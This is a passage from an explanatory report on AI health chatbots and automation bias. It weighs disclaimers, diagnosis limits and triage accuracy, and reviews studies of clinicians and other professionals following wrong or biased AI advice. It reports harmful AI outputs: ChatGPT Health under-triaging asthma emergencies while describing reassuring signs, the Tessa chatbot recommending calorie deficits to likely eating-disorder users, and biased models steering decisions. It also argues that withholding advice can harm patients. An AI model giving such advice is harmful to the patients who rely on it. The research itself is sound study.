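$$\frac{\text{cost of an error}}{\text{cost of a missed benefit}} > \frac{p \times a}{(1-p) \times b}$$

If the warning has the same effect on people but the chatbot's accuracy changes, the result is very different.

| Answers that are right | Errors prevented | Good decisions lost | An error must cost more than |
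|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 0.5 missed benefits |
| 90% | 20 | 90 | 4.5 missed benefits |
| 95% | 10 | 95 | 9.5 missed benefits |
| 99% | 2 | 99 | 49.5 missed benefits |

A medical error can easily do 4.5 times as much harm as a missed benefit. A warning is well worth having if the wrong answer tells someone with a heart attack to rest and the right answer would have saved someone else an unnecessary appointment. But the right answer is sometimes "go to hospital now", and a blanket warning applies equally to that answer. A patient who distrusts it may lose as much as one who believes false reassurance.

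In the example, people who reject a right answer get nothing in its place. If the warning instead sends them to a pharmacist who gives the same advice, they lose only some time. How much harm a warning does therefore depends on whether people can get advice elsewhere, and KFF found that many people turn to AI because they can't afford a doctor or get an appointment.

### Warnings about specific weaknesses

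The trade-off would improve if a warning made people doubt mainly the answers that were likely to be wrong. Blanchard and colleagues consider this more promising than general warnings, although the evidence is limited. They cite work by Cabrera and colleagues in which reading descriptions of where an AI tended to fail helped people catch more of its errors in three kinds of task. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers when these came with links to sources, which made the answers easier to check. Explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers.

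*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested a specific warning on 418 UK adults. Each person looked at 15 photographs of skin lesions, each with an AI's estimate of melanoma risk and a score for how reliable that estimate was. Beforehand, some people received only basic information, while others also saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones, or both. A fifth group saw both and was also told that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's estimate.

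The researchers asked people how much they trusted each prediction and how accurate they thought it was, then compared the ratings with six measures of the AI's actual performance. The group that learned about the effect of altered photographs and the group given only basic information differed significantly in three of the six comparisons for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy. Scores on a general questionnaire about trust in the system did not differ significantly once the researchers accounted for people's earlier attitudes to AI. Showing people good and bad examples made little difference.

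Ventura and colleagues conclude that how closely people's trust matched the AI's performance, or their calibration, depended far more on the cases they saw than on the information they received beforehand. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in calibration, and the information added about 3%. Part of this gap comes from how calibration is calculated. Someone who rates every prediction at 70% will look well calibrated if the AI was right on 70% of their cases and badly calibrated if it was right on half of them, even if they learned nothing from the cases. The gap was much smaller for the trust ratings themselves, where the cases explained 6.4% of the variation and the information added 5.4%. People also did not become better calibrated as they worked through the 15 cases.

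Even marking the exact errors may not be enough for people who depend on AI. *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* describes two experiments in which people who had come to depend on AI trusted it more and were less sensitive to inaccurate health information. Highlighting the incorrect passages did not correct this, even when the researchers increased the highlights from three to six.

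People's caution may depend more on what an answer recommends than on any disclaimer attached to it. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people to judge 15 imaginary chatbot answers about health. Half said they would seek a second opinion after an answer about a harmless rash, compared with 89% after an answer that told the user to ignore their heartburn because heartburn is never dangerous. Both answers had disclaimers. The percentages for answers without disclaimers covered much the same range. The researchers did not vary the disclaimer separately from the rest of the answer, so the study can't show what effect the disclaimers had, but people clearly were not responding to them alone.

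### The decline of medical disclaimers

Disclaimers became rarer in AI models' answers while researchers were testing them. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 common patient questions to 17 models released between 2022 and 2025, asking each question three times. They counted as disclaimers only statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for the 2023 models, 7.5% for the 2024 models and 0.97% for the 2025 models.

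The 2022 figure comes from a single model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the yearly averages partly reflect which companies' models were tested. But the rate also fell across OpenAI's models, from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4, 14.7% for GPT-4 Turbo and zero for GPT-4.5. Of the other 2025 models, Grok 3 gave no disclaimers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them in 1.8% of answers and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2.1%.

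| Type of question | GPT-3.5 Turbo (2022) | All models, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 80.7% | 12.6% |
| Symptoms and treatment | 27.3% | 14.1% |
| Emergencies | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Test results | 9.6% | 5.2% |
| Medication safety and interactions | 0.3% | 2.5% |

None of the 2025 models gave a disclaimer on questions about emergencies, test results or medication. Sharma and colleagues also report that the disclaimer rate for questions about medical images fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their result for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type of image.

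Chatbots may still have been recommending doctors, because Sharma and colleagues deliberately left phrases such as "I suggest you consult your physician" out of their count. They also reached the models through programming interfaces, so they did not count notices that a website displays around the chat, such as ChatGPT's standard warning. These choices may explain why other studies, cited by Denecke and Gabarron, found health disclaimers in 70% to 100% of chatbot answers. The tests ended in April 2025, and the companies have since replaced the models with newer ones that may behave differently.

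Sharma and colleagues could not tell from the outside why the disclaimers disappeared. They suggest that developers may have prioritized fluent, engaging conversation. They also found that models which interpreted medical images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers, which could mean developers saw less need for them. But later models are generally more accurate, so the two trends could also have coincided without one causing the other.

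Better accuracy would be a reasonable ground for removing blanket warnings, because as answers improve, warnings discourage more good decisions for every error they prevent. But by the same reasoning, developers should have kept warnings longest where mistakes do the most harm, and answers about emergencies and drug interactions had the fewest. OpenAI has kept the disclaimer in its terms of use, where it may protect the company but a patient reading an answer will not see it.

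Sharma and colleagues recommend a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is. Including one every time would bring back a kind of warning that has done little in most experiments, and repetition would probably weaken it further. Adapting it to the case is a better idea, but the useful part may then be the advice about what to do next. Someone with a sudden, severe headache gains more from being told to go to hospital tonight than from reading that the chatbot is not a doctor. The count of disclaimers excluded recommendations to seek care, so it can't show whether answers became less safe as disclaimers disappeared.

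## Does avoiding a diagnosis avoid steering the patient?

An answer that names no disease can still steer a patient. Its effect depends on how urgent it makes the problem sound, which reassuring details it mentions, which option it lists first and what it leaves out. A limit on diagnosis doesn't restrict any of these, because none of them counts as a diagnosis.

### Testing ChatGPT Health on urgency

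Two days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai began testing how urgently it told people to seek care. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), they wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood results. Three doctors used clinical guidelines to decide how urgently each of the 60 cases needed care.

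The researchers then presented each vignette under 16 conditions, varying the patient's race and gender, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, such as having no insurance. Each of the 960 answers had to include one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency room now). The table shows the results for the 30 vignettes that had a single correct answer.

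| Correct advice | Vignettes | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 35.2% | 64.8% | – |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 93.0% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 76.9% | 21.9% | 1.2% |
| Go to the emergency room now | 4 | 48.4% | – | 51.6% |

ChatGPT Health did worst on the least and most urgent problems. It told many people to see a doctor for problems they could have watched at home, and in 33 of 64 answers about emergencies it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of getting emergency care.

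The emergency figure comes from only four vignettes, which covered a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. After a reviewer for the journal questioned the small sample, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta). ChatGPT Health gave the right advice in all 128 answers, although OpenAI may have updated the model between the two tests. The same reviewer pointed out that the 960 answers are less evidence than they seem, because the 16 experimental conditions hardly affected the results.

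A limit on diagnosis would not have prevented these errors. The asthma patients already knew they had asthma. In some of the ketoacidosis cases, ChatGPT Health named the condition despite its stated limit. One answer correctly described the patient's results as "most consistent with early or mild diabetic ketoacidosis", but then recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Without the diagnosis, the patient would have received the same wrong advice and had less reason to question it.

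The explanations could also have reassured a real patient. One described the person with asthma as "still talking in full sentences and not using accessory muscles, which is reassuring". That was true, but four doses of an inhaler had not stopped the attack. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes this as a common pattern, in which the tool identified dangerous findings in its explanation but still reassured the patient.

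A remark from a friend or relative playing down the symptoms affected the advice only in borderline cases, where the doctors accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency. In those cases, ChatGPT Health departed from its usual answer 13.3% of the time with the remark and 3.3% without it. Ramaswamy and colleagues say that most of these changes were towards less urgent care, but only 21 of the 40 were, and eight of the 40 happened without the remark. The remark seems to have made the advice less stable without clearly pushing it in one direction. Among the more urgent cases with a single correct answer, under-triage was slightly less common with the remark (13.4%) than without it (17.9%), but the difference was not significant.

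### How much of the error came from the format?

OpenAI told the medical magazine Pulse that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. The researchers had prompted the model to rely only on the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much these instructions mattered. ChatGPT Health was not available to them in Australia, so they used other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

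They first tested scenarios of their own. In one, about an asthma attack, the answer format changed how often some models recommended emergency care. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it in none of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, but in all 25 when it could answer the same message in its own words. GPT-5.2 went from 4 of 25 to all 25, while two Claude models scored 25 in both formats. An earlier version of the paper concluded that the format, not the models' ability, caused the failures.

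The researchers withdrew that general claim after a second study, in which six models answered Ramaswamy's 60 vignettes in four formats. Two formats kept the original wording, and two presented the same facts in words a patient might use. The last column covers only the four emergency vignettes.

| Wording of the message | Form of the answer | Acceptable advice | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
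| Original | Letter, with the original rules | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's words | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's words | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time the models did worse on emergencies when they could answer freely. But every free-text answer that counted as under-triage told the patient to get care the same day. In the symptoms-only ketoacidosis case, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, see someone today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check them. The four-letter scale has no level for "today", so the AI judges put this advice under "24–48 hours".

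The difference matters because a patient could take "within 48 hours" as permission to wait until the day after tomorrow. A plan with conditions is safer, but only if the patient follows it. The order of the options could matter too. The models typically answered the symptoms-only asthma case by suggesting "urgent care or the emergency department", and a patient may choose the first option.

The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies. ChatGPT Health missed one of the four emergency vignettes in their plainest version, which had no relative's remark or obstacle to care. Every model had difficulty with the symptoms-only asthma case in every format, but the doctor who checked a sample of the answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not agree that the case clearly needed the emergency room.

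The reply does not rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health either, because the researchers did not test it. They also did not test any model in a conversation. In 37% of the free-text answers, the model asked the patient at least one question, but nobody replied. One problem in the original data has little to do with the format. ChatGPT Health was given the same ketoacidosis blood results 16 times, always with the same rules, and recommended the emergency room 11 times and a doctor within 48 hours five times. Only the patient's race and gender, the relative's remark and the obstacle to care varied.

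Models may also be worse at judging urgency than at naming a disease. When Bean and colleagues gave their scenarios directly to the models, all three named a relevant condition far more often than they chose the best action. The scores are not strictly comparable, because several conditions could count as relevant but only one action counted as best. If the pattern holds, though, a limit on diagnosis removes the part of the advice that models do better and leaves patients with their weaker judgment of urgency.

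### Instructions and descriptions

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence that the form of an AI's output affects decisions. In 2021, the researchers asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline. Each call was about a man having a mental health emergency, and participants chose whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers told them to call the police only if the man might become violent. They randomly varied whether the summary described him as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

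One group decided without AI, and the others saw output from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The researchers had trained two versions, and the biased version suggested calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. Some participants saw the output worded as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help"), and others saw it worded as a description ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence").

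People who decided without AI showed no significant bias. With biased instructions, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. Non-experts' odds were 1.55 and 1.72 times as high for the same comparisons. With biased flags, neither group showed a significant difference by race or religion.

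The next table shows how much a suggestion to call the police raised the odds that people did so. A value of 1 means the suggestion had no effect.

| Participants | Unbiased instruction | Biased instruction | Unbiased flag | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

The flag was almost an instruction, since participants knew to call the police if there was a risk of violence. They still followed it much less than an actual instruction. For non-experts, flags had no detectable effect, whether or not the model was biased. Ignoring the flags protected these participants from the model's bias, but it would also have made them miss any useful warnings.

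Clinicians appeared to do better because they followed the unbiased flags and ignored the biased ones. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model recommended the police so often that clinicians stopped finding it reasonable. But the margins of error for the two results overlap, so this is weak evidence that clinicians can tell good flags from bad ones. Bo and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they left out the AI's answers to logic questions.

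These results count against a limit on diagnosis. A chatbot that can say "see a doctor this week" but not "this looks like a skin infection" gives an instruction and leaves out the description, the form of advice that people find easier to set aside. The comparison is loose, because participants were deciding about a stranger, and a frightening diagnosis may influence a patient far more than a flag on a call summary.

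Descriptions can steer people too. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper on AI decision support, argues that purely descriptive systems are not neutral, because the information they give can favour some goals over others. For example, software that reports a patient's risk of cancer but not the risks of a biopsy makes the biopsy look more attractive without recommending it.

### What an answer leaves out

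Missing advice is hard for a patient to notice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured how often it could cause harm, using 100 cases built from questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, specialists and other doctors rated many possible actions. Their ratings included how much harm could come from taking an unsuitable action or failing to take a necessary one.

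In the latest tests, run between April and June 2026, 24 AI systems gave advice that could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Clinical tools that search medical sources before answering made the fewest errors.

In many of these cases, the difficult question was what to do about a known disease. One woman with advanced melanoma had reacted severely to an immunotherapy drug and wanted to continue it. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and extra medication. A limit on diagnosis would not have changed either answer, because her melanoma had already been diagnosed.

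The grading probably overstates the number of omissions, because it often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Many omissions also concerned counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might provide without a reminder. The figures describe harm that could occur if someone treated the answer as complete, not harm to real patients. On the other hand, the cases contained the details that a doctor had thought relevant, which a patient might not know to include.

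Putting a doctor between the AI and the patient can create new omissions. Wu and colleagues also had 101 generalist doctors write plans for some of the cases. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the plans, but the doctors often left out the model's good recommendations, and their plans still scored lower than those of many AI systems working alone. Adding all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to the doctors' own plans would have produced better plans than either the doctors or the model did.

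Consumer products can omit things too. ChatGPT has a banner that directs people in crisis to a suicide helpline. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, each with and without medical measurements, and the banner appeared in only four of the 14 vignettes. In one scenario, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message contained no test results but in none of the 16 when the message included normal blood results, even though such results don't show that someone is safe.

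The researchers describe the banner as inverted relative to risk, because it appeared more reliably in a scenario where the person had not identified a method than in those where they had. Their full results support a weaker conclusion, that the banner was unreliable in both situations. Across all seven scenarios, it appeared in 17% of answers when the person had identified a method and 20% when they had not.

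### Tessa and ordinary wellness advice

General wellness advice can be harmful even when nobody attempts a diagnosis. Eating disorder experts designed the chatbot Tessa, with funding from the US National Eating Disorders Association, to deliver a prevention programme of eight ten-minute conversations. *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents' Body Image and Mental Health* reports that the programme had earlier reduced concerns about weight and shape among American women at risk.

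In May 2023, the association closed its human helpline, which nearly 70,000 people had used the year before, and turned to Tessa (WHYY, *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*). Critics soon reported that Tessa was recommending calorie counting and a large daily calorie deficit (CBS News, *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice*). Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had lived with an eating disorder for years, said Tessa suggested the same things that had led to her illness. The association had taken Tessa offline by the end of the month (Fortune, 2023).

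Michigan Public (2023) attributes Tessa's dieting advice to AI features added after the original design. The chatbot could then produce new kinds of responses, although its stated purpose stayed the same. Researchers had described Tessa as rule-based, meaning that it followed a script, but *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* points out that it also contained a proprietary AI algorithm.

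Advice to eat fewer calories is common on wellness websites and is harmless or useful for many people, but it was dangerous here because Tessa's users were likely to include people with eating disorders. A limit on diagnosis would not have blocked the advice, since Tessa could recommend a diet without naming a disease. To avoid the harm, Tessa would have had to assume that each user might have an eating disorder, which is closer to making a diagnosis than avoiding one. The reports came from individual users, so they show that Tessa gave the advice but not how many people followed it.

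### The cost of withholding a diagnosis

A stricter limit could forbid specific advice as well as diagnoses, but developers might find it hard to enforce. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) told GPT-4 and Llama 3 to support a health professional without giving specific diagnoses or treatment instructions, especially in emergencies. US regulators treat such diagnoses and instructions as the output of a medical device. Both models ended up following the rule on preventive care. When the researchers described five emergencies, five times each, GPT-4 broke the rule every time and Llama 3 broke it in 52% of its answers. Adding 48 examples from the regulator's guidance did not change the overall rates.

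The researchers tested 2024 versions of the models, and newer ones may follow such instructions more closely. But that would not always be better for the patient. GPT-4's answers included advice to give naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose, and adrenaline for a severe allergic reaction. Bystanders can give both, and a model that followed the rule might have left out advice that could save a life within minutes.

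Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate. That seems too generous, because their table lists aspirin among Llama 3's suggestions for a stroke, a severe allergic reaction and an opioid overdose. Aspirin can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding, and it treats neither of the other two emergencies. The experiment therefore also shows why someone might want the limit.

Wu and colleagues give a rough idea of the harm that giving no advice could do. They scored an imaginary adviser who recommended nothing and found potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than for any AI system they tested. A chatbot that declines to answer does less harm than this if the patient then sees a doctor, so the comparison is more realistic for people who have no doctor to turn to.

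Naming a likely disease can also make advice easier to act on. A person with diabetes who reads that they may have ketoacidosis knows why they should check their ketones now, and can name the condition when they call the clinic. Someone told only to "see a doctor soon" may book an appointment for next week. None of these experiments measured such delays in real patients, but the risk from delay is probably greatest for illnesses that become dangerous before the symptoms feel serious.

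A limit on diagnosis may also send too many people to the doctor. ChatGPT Health gave overly urgent advice in 95% of answers about home-care cases when it was given only symptoms and history, compared with 34% when it was also given measurements. Ramaswamy and colleagues did not test whether OpenAI's limit on diagnosis contributed to this. But it is hard for a tool to explain why someone with a headache can safely stay at home if it cannot tell them that they probably have a tension headache.

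Naming the wrong disease can also delay care if the patient stops looking for other explanations. A chatbot can reduce that risk by naming the likely disease and explaining how to check whether that diagnosis is wrong, as the models did when they told the patient with suspected ketoacidosis which readings to check and when to go to hospital.

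## Do professionals catch wrong advice?

Unlike most patients, a doctor can check a chatbot's advice against training, guidelines and colleagues' opinions, so doctors should catch many more mistakes. OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT for Healthcare rely on this assumption. Researchers have tested it by deliberately giving professionals wrong advice.

### Doctors who were free to ignore ChatGPT

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an experiment run between June and August 2025, in which 44 doctors in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. For each case they could read a recommendation from GPT-4o, ignore it, or look things up elsewhere. For half of the doctors, the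 researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), doctors earned points for naming plausible diagnoses, giving the evidence for and against each, choosing the most likely one and proposing next steps. Three other doctors graded the answers without knowing who had received the flawed advice.

| Average score over six cases | Error-free advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% CI) |
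|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, doctors with flawed advice scored about 62% for their top choice on the other three, almost 29 points below the other group. They still usually reached the right diagnosis, so their freedom to overrule ChatGPT prevented some mistakes. But only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Among those who did, the gap was probably larger, perhaps around 40 points.

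The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show how much of the loss came from doctors being misled. The comparison group had good advice in every case, so part of the gap may be help that the other doctors didn't get. A doctor who misdiagnosed a case after reading a wrong recommendation, but would have misdiagnosed it alone too, adds to the gap without having been misled. The trial also can't show whether the training helped, because everyone received it, but it does show that 20 hours of training wasn't enough to protect doctors from the AI's errors.

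### A biased model and its explanations

An earlier American study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Participants judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They first did this without AI and were right 73.0% of the time.

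Predictions from a standard AI model raised the clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and predictions from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3. These clinicians would have done better with no advice than with the biased predictions, which the trial in Pakistan could not establish for its doctors. On these figures, a mixture of standard and biased predictions would leave clinicians less accurate than with no advice once more than about a fifth of the predictions were biased.

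Regulators had recommended that AI models explain their output so that users could spot mistakes. Jabbour and colleagues therefore gave about half the clinicians image-based explanations, which mark the parts of an X-ray that influenced the model. With explanations, the biased model lowered accuracy by 9.1 points instead of 11.3. The difference was not significant, and the true effect could be anything from a small harm to a benefit of about seven points. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that explanations also added little when 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's predictions, and to 88.5% with both predictions and explanations.

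A highlighted area on an X-ray shows which part of the image the model relied on, but not whether the model interpreted it correctly. A clinician who sees a highlighted patch of lung still has to decide whether it is pneumonia.

### How much experience helps

Experience might give professionals better grounds for rejecting bad advice. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* with 27 radiologists, who read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

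| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experienced radiologists did much better than inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced then got more than half of the images wrong. Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious an image was, an error that can lead to unnecessary tests.

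These figures are too high to use as estimates for hospitals. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the system was simulated, so the study measured how radiologists responded to advice they believed came from a new AI product. Every image came with a suggestion, so the study does not show how many of the 12 images the radiologists would have misjudged without one.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* included that comparison and had a more encouraging result. Nine readers looked at the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a bulge in the wall of an artery. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable when they worked alone and only 23.3% when they saw the AI's findings. Moderately experienced readers went from 60.0% to 46.7%, and very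 experienced readers stayed at 63.3%.

With 30 readings per group, the study is too small to show that experts are immune to wrong advice. Its result may also differ from the mammography result because the tasks differ. An expert can recognise a harmless variation in an artery, but neighbouring categories on a scale of suspicion may both seem defensible.

Evidence from patient care is older and concerns simpler software. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. The clinicians caught a much larger share of errors than the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment, but the software still led to unnecessary treatment even though it could not prescribe anything.

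A recent trial with real patients found no sign that doctors directly adopt what a chatbot writes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the clinical notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with the notes of those who did not. A classifier could barely tell the notes apart, and the two groups did not differ significantly in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. The paper presents this as compelling evidence against direct adoption, but it is weaker evidence that doctors catch errors, because the comparison does not separate wrong advice from right. If the chatbot mostly suggested what the doctors would have written anyway, the notes would be similar even if doctors had copied it.

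### Discriminatory advice in hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested professionals outside medicine in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game that measured how much borrowed money they would return. They then used the results to train programs to predict who would do well. A "generic" program used gender and nationality, and a "fair" one left them out.

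In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these applicants. Some worked alone, and others saw grades from one of the two programs. The researchers told users of the generic program that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them which characteristics it favoured.

Professionals who worked alone tended to prefer women. Those who used the fair program showed no such preference, and those who used the generic program, which strongly favoured men, discriminated against women. They followed the generic program as readily as others followed the fair one, even though they had been told about its bias.

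This happened even though the professionals did not follow either program very often. When a program gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. But a slight push in the same direction in every decision can still produce discrimination across a large group of applicants, even if nobody obviously defers to the program. A manager who looked only at how often staff overruled the program would have thought that oversight was working.

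The experiment tested whether the professionals were willing to reject the advice, as well as whether they could recognise the problem. They earned more when the applicant they chose performed well, and most would have earned significantly more by always following either program. The generic program's advice was therefore discriminatory but profitable, so someone who noticed the bias still had a reason to follow it. The professionals gave up money by overruling the programs so often, and they did not prevent the discrimination.

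EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. In follow-up interviews, professionals asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule a system and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The lack of feedback is a serious problem in hiring and lending. An employer, for example, rarely finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done, so even experienced professionals may have had little chance to learn which recommendations to distrust.

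### Why qualified people miss errors

One explanation is anchoring, in which people start from the first answer they see and do not move far enough from it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared different ways of presenting a diagnosis. The study gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, with or without advice from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The last two columns show how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's.

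| Form of the advice | GPT-4 was right | Match when diagnosis and explanation were right | Match when both were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little explanation | 75% | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| Five diagnoses, most likely first | 65% | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 90.8% | 30.4% |

For the list, the table counts only the first diagnosis. Radiologists agreed with wrong answers most often in this format, which is surprising because doctors often draw up such lists themselves to avoid settling on one answer too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, which discourages people from considering anything else. The result is tentative, because GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format and the figures rest on four to seven wrong diagnoses. Some radiologists may also have reached the same wrong answer on their own.

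This experiment gives little support to another possible cause, fluent justification, a danger NEJM Clinician calls a "fluency trap". Radiologists who read detailed reasoning for a wrong diagnosis agreed with it no more often than those who read a short answer. Krügel and colleagues also found that ChatGPT's moral verdicts were as influential without their reasoning as with it. But even GPT-4's short answers were fluent, so neither experiment shows what would happen if a chatbot wrote hesitantly.

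Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helps doctors notice its mistakes. Radiologists who saw this reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. But GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, so these radiologists received better advice. Their advantage remained after one statistical adjustment for this, but disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. Better advice may therefore explain as much of the improvement as better checking does.

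The cost of checking is a more general explanation, and Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, presents it as a mathematical model. A recruiter has to accept or reject a candidate who is good with probability *p*. An AI gives the candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1. Good candidates tend to score high and weak ones low, and a number *a* sets how sharply the AI separates them. When *a* is 1, the score is meaningless, and as *a* grows, it becomes more reliable. After seeing the score, the recruiter estimates the probability that the candidate is good as

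$$P = \frac{p\,s^{a-1}}{p\,s^{a-1} + (1-p)(1-s)^{a-1}}$$

The recruiter can then follow the AI or check. Checking always reveals the truth but takes effort *C*, measured as a fraction of the value of a correct decision. It is worthwhile only if the AI leaves enough doubt, meaning that *P* lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. The table shows the model's results when half the candidates are good and *C* is one fifth.

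| AI's accuracy alone | Cases the recruiter checks | AI's errors the recruiter catches | Final decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 90% | 96% | 1.4% |
| 75% | 60% | 84% | 4.0% |
| 88% | 26% | 70% | 3.7% |
| 94% | 12% | 64% | 2.2% |
| 97% | 6% | 61% | 1.2% |

As the AI improves, the recruiter checks less and catches a smaller share of its mistakes. At first the final decisions get worse, because the recruiter's checking declines faster than the AI improves. Later the AI becomes accurate enough to make up for the reduced checking. The recruiter behaves sensibly throughout, so human review can become less effective even when the reviewer isn't lazy or careless.

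In medicine, it is usually the doctor who spends time checking the AI's advice and the patient who bears most of the harm from a mistake. If doctors weigh only the consequences for themselves, they will check less often than their patients would want. Professional duty and the threat of losing a licence narrow this gap, but the model does not include them.

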